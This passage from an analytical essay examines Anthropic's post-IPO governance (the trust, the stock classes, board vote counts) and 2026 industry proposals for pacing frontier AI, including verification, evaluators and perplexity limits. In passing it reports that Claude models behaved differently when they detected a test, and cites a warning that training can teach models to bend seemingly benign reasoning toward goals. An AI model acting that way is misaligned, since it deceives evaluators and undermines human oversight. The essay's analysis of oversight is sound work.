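That majority lasted less than two months. Kreps resigned in May, and loops found his seat still vacant on 7 October. His departure left three directors chosen by the trustees and three others: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The trustees could have ended this by filling the seat, so they cannot blame the founders for it.

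The trustees have changed too. The original five included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. The other three ran charitable organizations. One of the newer trustees is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and former judge. When Anthropic announced his appointment, the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, said the trust needed leaders who understood AI's role in "geopolitical competition". Another is the economist Ben Bernanke, who won a Nobel Prize for work on banks and financial crises. Anthropic quoted him in its announcement as saying that AI's effects would depend partly on "the institutions we build around it".

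Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That is a little unfair to Cuéllar, who helped lead California's working group on frontier AI models. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and a former judge like Cuéllar may be better than a machine-learning researcher at making executives follow a rule. But if neither the trustees nor their directors can tell when the company's technical argument for releasing a model is weak, they depend on the managers they are supposed to oversee. Both the 2023 announcement and the 2026 filing list AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise.

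### Five classes of stock

Anthropic went public in November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion. Buyers got very little control for their money. Of the five classes of common stock, only one was for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, pointed out. The cover of the filing by Anthropic describes them:

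| Class | Holder | Voting power | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and other stockholders | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
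| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The single Class F share always carries slightly more votes than all the other shares combined, about 1,004 for every 1,000. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the filing, selling more Class A stock does not dilute its voting power. The co-founders can also vote any Class A shares they own, which takes their total above 50.1%. If a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

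Founders often keep control this way. Mark Zuckerberg has more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares. At the New York Times Company, a family trust elects most of the board. Anthropic combined both arrangements but divided the powers between two groups. The founders have the general votes, and trustees with no stake in the company elect directors.

Class F votes do not count in elections of Class T directors, who the filing says will be a majority of the board. But Ortutay reported that the trust directly elects only three of the seven directors. Stockholders elect another three, and the founders' majority lets them decide those elections. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

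The trust had four seats of its own before the offering, so it has lost power. It can still have a majority, but the fourth seat now requires the committee's consent. The first plan, in 2023, would have given the trust three of five seats, or 60% of the board. Its three unconditional seats are now 43% of the board.

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have independent directors choose its nominees. Because the trust controls so much of the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" and exempt from that rule, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the nominating committee, which can reject the trust's choice for the deciding seat.

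### Counting the votes on a delay

The trustees cannot order Anthropic to delay a model's release. Popular AI noted that, under the filing, they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. If the trustees wanted three more months of testing for a finished model and the founders wanted to release it immediately, the trustees would need the board to order the delay.

Assume that the three directors elected by the trust favor a delay and the three elected by stockholders oppose it. (Directors may vote against the wishes of whoever elected them, so this is the simplest case rather than a prediction.)

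| Seventh director | Votes for delay | Votes against | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with the trustees | 4 | 3 | The board orders a delay |
| Agrees with the founders | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead |
| Abstains, or the seat is empty | 3 | 3 | No majority for a delay |

If one of its own three directors wavers, the trust can replace that director. But it cannot get a fourth vote without the seventh director, whom it cannot appoint or remove alone. The founders cannot install a loyal ally in that seat either, because the trust nominates the candidate. The two sides will probably settle on someone neither can fully count on for support, and that person would decide a dispute like this one.

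A deadlocked board would favor the founders over the trustees, because managers can proceed with a release unless the board stops them. The trustees would need four votes to block a release, so the founders would only have to keep them from reaching four. Before the offering, Dario Amodei could also have used his tie-breaking vote. The founders would therefore lose little if their committee kept rejecting nominees and the seventh seat stayed empty.

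The board could reverse that advantage by adopting a standing rule that no model above a certain level of danger may go on sale without its approval. A three–three tie would then block the release. It is unclear whether Anthropic has such a rule. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who runs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, as saying he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for managers to defer to the board on such decisions.

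With four votes, directors could dismiss the chief executive as well as delay a model. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he soon returned and most of the directors who had removed him left. Anthropic's trustees and the directors they choose would have to expect similar pressure from employees, many of whom own stock that could lose value during a long delay. They would also have to consider what the founders and employees could do to the trust itself.

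### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic calls the stockholders' power to change the trust by supermajority a "failsafe". Until November 2025, one threshold for using it was 75% of voting power, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026). The threshold then reportedly rose to 85%. This made the trust safer, because stockholders with just over 15% of the votes could now block a change, down from just over 25%. But the 75% figure excluded some classes of stock, and there was a second route, which required separate majorities among the founders and the holders of preferred stock.

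In June, Fortune (2026) described an academic paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. In early October 2026, loops found nothing in Anthropic's latest certificate of incorporation that would allow the trust to be overruled. Converting the Class T share to ordinary stock required consent from the trust itself and a supermajority of several other classes. loops inferred that any failsafe must be in the private trust agreement.

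If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, the public filing later that month made them a greater threat to it than impatient investors. Public stockholders cannot outvote Class F on general matters even if they all agree. The trust is better protected against investors than it was in 2023, but less protected against the founders.

That is a serious weakness because the trust's whole point, as Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, is to be able to act against "massively incentivized stakeholders", which include the founders and employees. They might also be the people most committed to the mission, and employees could refuse to help the founders override the trustees. But an employee deciding whether to support a long delay would have the value of their own shares at stake, which the trustees never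 do.

The founders' advantage is temporary. Once most of them have gone and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL. About a third of the seats will be up for election each year, so a hostile buyer would normally need at least two elections to win a majority. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic then. The trust may therefore become most powerful after the period in which Anthropic's founders expect the most dangerous AI to arrive. Anthropic also planned for the possibility that someone outside the mission would acquire the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit.

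### What the trustees are known to have done

The clearest evidence of the trust's influence is the directors it has chosen. Two of them, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, and a third, Hastings, is the lead independent director. Directors in these positions can ask hard questions, but the appointments alone do not show that any of them has done so or changed a decision.

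The best-known case in which the trustees may have influenced a product is Claude Mythos. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave selected organizations access. The trustees reportedly encouraged this. If so, it was the kind of advice Anthropic had in mind in 2023, since a model that was very good at hacking could harm many people who had never bought it.

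This is weak evidence that the trust can restrain the company. The trustees encouraged a limited release but did not order it, and the founders wanted one too. The founders opened the prospectus with a letter about holding back their most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards. Without minutes or a recorded vote, nobody outside the company can tell whether Anthropic would have released Mythos more widely if the trustees had said nothing. Stronger evidence would be a case in which the trust's directors stopped the founders from doing something they wanted to do, but no such case is publicly known.

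Agreement does not show whether the trust has influence. Executives may drop a reckless plan early because they expect the board to reject it, but outsiders could not tell this apart from a trust with no influence at all. The trustees' advice on the February 2026 decision to give up the pledge to pause would be more revealing, because Anthropic was loosening a promise and critics objected. The public does not know what the trustees advised.

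### Mission, danger and profit in the prospectus

Anthropic wrote *Core views* in 2023 for people interested in AI safety and the 2026 filing for people deciding whether to buy its stock. Both describe much the same mission. In the filing, Anthropic wants to "help bring humanity safely into an era" of transformative AI, which it expects to have a potentially decisive influence on human affairs. But safety research, a major reason for its existence in 2023, is now one part of a much larger business.

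Anthropic's treatment of danger has changed more. *Core views* included a pessimistic scenario in which nobody should build very advanced AI. Mowshowitz found only a brief mention of existential risk in the filing. He thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and trying to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Anthropic also would not slow down on its own.

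But the filing is more concrete than *Core views* about the dangers of models that already exist. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, listed several of its warnings. Claude models have behaved differently when they detected a test, Anthropic does not monitor all of its deployments, and the company may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. An ordinary software company would hate to admit these things. In 2023 Anthropic was mostly describing what future systems might do, and by 2026 it had examples. However, the possibility that the whole project is a mistake has nearly disappeared in the filing.

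Both texts describe a model that Anthropic held back. The founders' letter in the filing describes the 2026 delay as "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". That delay gave Anthropic time to build safeguards for a model that was ahead of the field, whereas holding back the first Claude in 2022 kept the company from pushing the field forward.

Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks this restraint is also a business model. Banks, insurers and drugmakers pay for AI they can trust, and Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude free of advertising, which would reward the company for holding users' attention. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2023, when it called public benefit and commercial success "often strongly synergistic". That is probably true of many decisions, but it isn't true of a decision to delay a model that customers would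 buy.

Anthropic's finances would make such a delay expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's amended filing added third-quarter 2026 revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The filing also showed $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power. Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate to cover them, so it is counting on very fast growth. It could probably afford a short pause, since Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand even before the offering, but a long one would be much harder to afford.

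### The 5% fund and the founders' 80%

Anthropic's clearest promises of broad benefit are about its owners' wealth. On 18 October 2026, eight days before the public filing, the company announced a plan to put 5% of its stock into a fund. Ortutay described this as a pledge of "at least" 5% to a public benefit fund, and reported that the founders had committed to donate 80% of their wealth.

At the offering price, 5% of Anthropic is worth about $75 billion, which would make the fund one of the largest charitable endowments in the world. But besides gifts to nonprofits, the money could support Anthropic's mission in other ways, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. Since Anthropic thinks building frontier models serves its mission, the range of those other uses could be very broad. It would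 help to know who will control the fund and what it may not pay for.

The founders' 80% pledge covers a larger share of a smaller amount, and it could also affect how they run the company. If a safety delay cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, a founder's 1% stake worth $15 billion would lose $1.5 billion. A founder who had made no pledge would bear all of that loss, but one who kept the pledge would bear $300 million, and good causes would lose the other $1.2 billion.

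That means caution would cost the founders less money, though $300 million is still a strong incentive for most people. A founder might also come to see keeping the share price high as a moral duty, because a fall would mean fewer vaccines or less safety research. OpenAI's critics raised a similar concern about the Foundation's shares. Anthropic's trustees, at least, have no financial claim on the company and no endowment to protect.

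Both pledges are more specific about sharing the gains from AI than anything in *Core views*. They share money but not control, and the donors will have a large say in who receives it. The OpenAI Foundation already holds about 26% of OpenAI, much more than Anthropic's 5%. A fair comparison would also count the founders' donations, but these are personal promises that may take decades to carry out.

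### Secrecy, founder control and an unclear standard

The oldest complaint about the trust is that outsiders have not been able to read its rules. Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could "actually do anything that stockholders don't like". Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed more than three years after its launch and four days before the public filing. loops identified a second private document, a voting agreement that might oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

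This secrecy is hard to justify, because a rival would learn nothing useful from the rules for replacing a trustee, as it might from details of how a model is trained. Publishing both agreements would let outsiders check whether the trust is as strong as Anthropic claims. Without them, even a careful reader of the certificate cannot be sure how much power the trustees have.

Anthropic has a better case for the founders' control. In its filing, the company calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", KSL reported. They gave up revenue to hold Mythos back, and without the Class F share, public investors could vote for directors who would not make that choice. Giving the trust complete control would also have problems, because its five members choose their successors, no voter can remove them, and they could turn out to be timid or wrong. Requiring the trustees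 and founders to agree on the seventh director is a reasonable protection against that.

But this protects Anthropic against almost everyone except its founders. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the structure was one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen, but called it "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. He thought the founders' part in selecting the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Gadinis was more definite about the limits, telling Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with their directors would have to go to the effort of removing them and "may not be able to remove a majority", which the vote count supports.

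The trust is more independent than the OpenAI Foundation but less powerful. The Foundation can fill OpenAI's whole board and halt a release, but it shares directors with OpenAI and owns a large amount of its stock. Anthropic's trustees have no such conflicts, but they can be sure of filling only three board seats. It is hard to say which arrangement would work better in a crisis, because a body needs both the will to refuse and enough votes to enforce its decision.

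The trustees would also need to know what counts as public benefit. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly". She worried that people in Silicon Valley are so convinced they are helping humanity that they might not ask the right questions about how to measure it. Companies report profit every quarter, but "the long-term benefit of humanity" can justify either releasing a model because it might cure diseases or withholding it because it might help someone make a weapon. Other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller and offer little guidance.

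Gadinis thinks that going public may help, because investors will keep asking questions and Anthropic will want to answer them. In his article, he rated the company well on writing rules and explaining its decisions but saw monitoring as its weak point. He pointed out that insiders at failing companies have usually known about the problem long before anyone else. This matters as much for the trust as for investors, because a trustee who never hears about a dangerous test result cannot ask a director to act on it, however many board seats the trust has.

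## Promises to slow down only if rivals do

OpenAI wrote in its 2023 planning essay that it would likely be important for developers to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments, but it didn't say what it would do if others refused. OpenAI and Anthropic returned to the idea in 2026, when AI was speeding up research at both companies. Much of what they offered depended on conditions, usually that other developers slow down too.

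### Why a lab waits for its rivals

A lab that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to labs that don't, and the field may move almost as fast without it. Suppose two labs can each race or pace themselves. Pacing means limiting how fast their models improve without stopping work. The table shows each lab's score out of 10 for each outcome, counting both profit and the risk of disaster, with Lab A's score first. The scores are illustrative.

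| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A paces | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| Lab A races | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

Lab A does better by racing whatever Lab B does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if Lab B paces, and 4 instead of 1 if Lab B races. Lab B is in the same position, so both race and get 4, even though both would prefer the 8 they would get if they both paced.

If each lab could see what the other was doing, a promise to slow down as long as the other did would leave only two outcomes, 8 each if both slow down or 4 each if both race. But a lab can race in secret and hope for 10. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating lab with probability p, and the other lab then starts racing again, leaving both with 4. Cheating is then worth 4p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 6p on average, which is less than 8 if p is above one third. Inspection can therefore deter cheating even if it misses many violations.

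Inspectors have to catch cheating quickly. If the cheating lab has already built up enough of a lead to score 7 when they catch it, the probability of detection, p, must be above two thirds to deter it. If it would score 9 when caught, even certain detection would not deter it.

A lab that is very worried about disaster may not be tempted to cheat. If Lab A thinks winning a reckless race is worth only 6, it prefers to pace whenever Lab B does. It still wants inspections, because pacing while Lab B secretly races would leave it with 1.

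Even with inspections, the labs would still need to settle who slows down first. If each has promised to slow down only after the other does, both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their promises. A conditional promise is much more useful if it includes a date or event that starts the slowdown for everyone.

### Anthropic's offer in June

The clearest promise of this kind is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the company's in-house institute in June 2026. They reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems in May, and they thought AI might eventually design its own successors. They wrote that if systems for verifying a slowdown existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

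Anthropic would slow down only after someone builds the verification systems and its main competitors then slow down in a way it can check. Even then, it only "expects" to follow. An article in Lawfare described the company as prepared to halt its most lucrative work if competitors did too, which is slightly stronger than what Anthropic wrote. The part that did not depend on rivals was a promise to research verification and to bring policymakers, researchers and other AI companies together to discuss it.

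Favaro and Clark argued that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would achieve much less than a joint pause because it would only change which lab was in front. They acknowledged that a joint pause would be difficult, because developers can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and the chips and data have many other uses. They also wrote that a credible pause needs rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides disputes. Anthropic proposed none of these rules in June, so its offer did not define when a pause would start.

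Anthropic had options between a full stop and full speed. Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard's suggestion that the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier research while giving everyone else access. Howard opposes slowing AI down, but he was pointing out what a leading lab could do by itself if it wanted a slowdown. A rival could use the model to build a better one, so the suggestion would not freeze the frontier as Howard claimed it would. But a leading lab could limit its own use of AI in research, which is the practice Anthropic was warning about.

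### The employees' statement in July

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. Fortune (2026) noted the seniority of some signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

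Nobody who signed promised to slow anything down, and the signatures did not commit the companies. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics quickly accused the signatories of asking Washington to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself. That is a little unfair, since the statement asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. But some signatories ran research at their companies and could start developing those means without waiting for the government. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on the statement that labs should begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily.

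The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing the frontier" to mean influencing when AIs above a given level of capability arrive in a country or in the world. Amodei later used the phrase to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. A government could enforce the first kind of pacing with a date or a capability limit, but the second requires someone to judge whether the safety work is good enough.

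### OpenAI's September statements

OpenAI published two posts on AI-driven research in early September. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in the first that the number of experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August, but that people still decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Its agents had needed human help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours.

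The second was Pachocki's essay calling for research on recursive self-improvement to be steered and slowed. In it, he promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", regardless of what rivals did. He did not think any lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until governments and auditors could enforce shared requirements. Lehane likewise made pursuing fully autonomous self-improvement conditional on safety, not on what competitors did.

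These promises go further than Anthropic's June offer, and OpenAI's training pauses that autumn were consistent with them. They are also vaguer, because OpenAI decides what is "needed". Pachocki's best argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly was that the world would need them to defend itself against other AI. That argument is weaker if rivals also slow down, so even a company willing to act alone has a reason to slow down less when others don't.

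### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the July incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. His plan has three steps:

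1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
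3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and called on governments to require other companies to do the same. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments, though Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen in order.

Evaluators make cheating easier to detect, which raises p in the example of the two labs, but they do not themselves slow a company down. Evaluators at Anthropic make Anthropic easier to trust, but they tell it nothing about OpenAI or Google and so give it no more reason to trust them. Rivals would also need to see enough of what the evaluators find. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's autumn assessment, for example, so a competitor would have to rely largely on METR's conclusions. A summary that gives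 away no secrets may be enough for a general safety review, but companies about to give up a lead will probably want more.

### Why Amodei supports pacing now

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei wrote that the idea "made little sense back then", because researchers could have done little with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared trying to solve their alignment problems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it can go wrong, and Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

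This argument is persuasive about alignment research but weaker about institutions. Favaro and Clark cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a Cold War arms agreement, as an example of verification that had worked, but wrote that such systems took decades to build and "We don't have that long." Governments and companies could have used a slowdown in 2023 to start on inspections, common standards and legal protection for coordination, none of which required a dangerous model to study. Amodei himself listed time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing now, and a slowdown in 2023 would have provided that too.

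A pause in 2023 would still have had a serious disadvantage. Developers might have used up some of their willingness to wait before the dangerous models arrived, leaving less of it for 2026. That is a reason to save a full pause for later, but not to delay building the means to enforce one.

### The White House Accord and the November proposals

On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei wrote in November that the Accord supported industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. In a post that Mowshowitz later quoted, Altman said the labs had agreed under the Accord to establish standards and best practices for safety. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.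 The Accord gives rivals an occasion to discuss common limits, but shared best practices do not limit capability, and outside auditors may see less than evaluators with an employee's access.

Anthropic's stock-market filing in October was less ambitious about restraint than Amodei's essays. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic said it would not slow down on its own and warned that it would lose to rivals without recursive self-improvement. This is consistent with the September essay, in which the only unilateral step concerned inspection rather than speed. The warning may have more legal weight than the essay because it appears in a securities filing.

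In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside them. It would also limit the speed of development so that AI does not end up building its successors entirely by itself, and regulate the pace of frontier development as a whole. No developer would have to slow down first, at least within the United States, because all of them would have to comply at once. The law would also turn Anthropic's conditional promise into an obligation.

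Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken several actions as "first steps" toward following these principles voluntarily, and hoped to formalize them over time. By then, Anthropic had begun acting on the September promise by working with embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three kinds of data the company also published about its own pace: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures would help an inspector enforce a speed limit, but publishing them does not commit Anthropic to one.

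### OpenAI's proposal for limits on capability

At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different approach in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. These could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but a lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

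The post makes one strong statement that does not depend on anyone else: Altman and Brockman "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. They thought every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. But the limits themselves depend on an agreement. OpenAI argued that careful labs need shared rules so that they don't fall behind, and noted that its own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

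Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes too far, because a limit that moves can still be real if a lab has to prove something before moving it. But if each lab judged its own proof, Downes would be close to right.

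| Text, 2026 | Promised regardless of rivals | Depends on other developers | Requested of governments or society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, June | Research and talks on verification | A slowdown or temporary pause | Taking part in the talks |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nothing | Nothing | US support for an international effort to build pacing tools |
| Pachocki, September | Withholding further scaling "as needed" | A coordinated slowdown | Mandatory safety requirements and international coordination |
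| Amodei, September | Embedded evaluators | Common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Legal support and talks with authoritarian governments |
| Amodei, November | First steps, including work with evaluators | Nothing further | A law with five elements |
| OpenAI, 30 November | Never building superintelligence at the cost of human control | Evolving limits on capability | A decision on how far AI should exceed people |

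### Measuring capability with perplexity

Limiting capability requires a way to measure it. OpenAI prefers perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. As a language model reads a passage, it gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely options.

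Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this number, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should use the measure to inform shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the scores would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

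Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" when models reached a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithms are natural (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposed that developers commit not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

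Perplexity stays useful longer than most tests, because models eventually score close to 100% on those but can keep getting better at predicting text. It also works regardless of how much of the research AI has done. It reflects better training methods as well as larger computers, so a lab could not escape the limit just by becoming more efficient. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and build limits around.

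But scores from different companies are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 140. If one company divides the passage into 140 tokens and the other into 200, their models' losses per token are 1.0 and 0.7, so the second model looks much better although it isn't. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit.

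Dividing by words instead of tokens would fix that example, giving both models 1.4. It would not correct for differences in training data, since a model predicts familiar kinds of text more easily. The companies would also need a test passage that none of their models had seen, which is hard to guarantee once they all know which passage it is.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures. But he thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, and a limit on loss would give labs an incentive to get more out of that stage.

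OpenAI's history is good evidence for the first objection. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit on pretraining set just beyond GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that period, including the shift to models that reason in writing.

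A limit on pretraining could also make alignment harder. In his September essay, Pachocki warned that enough training on very hard objectives can teach a model to bend its apparently well-behaved thoughts to reach a goal. If labs compensated for the limit with more of this training, their models might be no less capable but harder to trust. Drawing on Anthropic's post, Lorica wrote that labs could also spend the wait finding better ways to train models, and progress could then jump when the limit loosened.

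In OpenAI's defense, Pachocki proposed using perplexity together with other measurements, and Kaplan wrote that a complete system would need to make up for the drawbacks, without saying it should ignore loss. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity may be more informative now than it was from 2023 to 2025. The companies disagree more about how much to rely on perplexity than about whether to measure it.

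Using several measures seems better than relying on one. Regulators could track perplexity, test scores after all training, and the share of research that AI performs, and require a safety review when any of them crossed a threshold. That would make it harder for a lab to satisfy the rule by moving its effort elsewhere. But nobody yet knows which dangerous abilities correspond to which perplexity score, so the first threshold would be partly a guess.

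### What antitrust law allows

Under American law, competitors may usually petition the government together, so the July statement was legally fairly safe. A private agreement between competitors to limit how quickly they improve their products is much riskier, even for safety reasons. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

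A conditional promise is harder to classify. Each company makes its own decision, but "we will slow down if you do" can look like an offer, and a rival's public reply can look like an acceptance. The consumers who sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026 alleged essentially this. To win, they must show that the companies actually agreed to something. Similar statements or conduct are not enough by themselves, so the suit may fail. It could still make the companies' lawyers nervous about the detailed talks that a real agreement would need.

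The Lawfare article argued that real and perceived uncertainty about antitrust law discourages safety collaboration, especially a coordinated pause, and called for policymakers to give clearer protection. Amodei also thought that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Kaplan's description of OpenAI's proposal suggests that labs could also reduce the antitrust risk by each adopting the same limits individually, without signing a contract. But if a lab adopts a limit only on the understanding that others will too, a court might still find that there was an agreement.

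A law would be the safest solution, because companies would be obeying the government and not each other. It would also address the reasonable worry that letting competitors agree on how fast to compete could weaken competition, which OpenAI wrote in its November proposal drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Unless regulators saw what the companies had agreed, an exemption for safety talks could protect an agreement that mostly kept prices high or new companies out.

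### China and developers who refuse

Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to slow down but also to stay ahead of China. In a paper about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead and that they currently have a substantial advantage in computing power. Amodei's plan includes both safety talks with China and continued limits on chip exports.

If China doesn't join a slowdown, the extra time American labs gain for safety work depends on that lead. Suppose American labs are nine months ahead and cut their pace in half while Chinese labs continue at full speed. The Chinese labs catch up in 18 months. In that time the American labs make nine months' worth of progress, so they gain nine extra months and use up their lead. In this simple model, choosing a different pace changes how long the Chinese labs take to catch up, but the extra time always equals the original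 lead.

The "extra year or two" that Amodei wants would therefore require either a lead of a year or two over China or Chinese cooperation. Export controls might lengthen the lead. Chinese labs may also learn from American models, so slower American progress could slow them too.

The Internet Governance Project (2026) objected to Anthropic's June post, arguing that getting rival states to commit to an institution is harder than working out what it should do. The Council on Foreign Relations agreed with Anthropic's warning but thought the company had understated the barriers to control. Both criticisms are fair. There has been a little progress since then. In November, Amodei noted that the White House had taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline falls far short of an inspection agreement, but the two countries can set one up before they trust each other.

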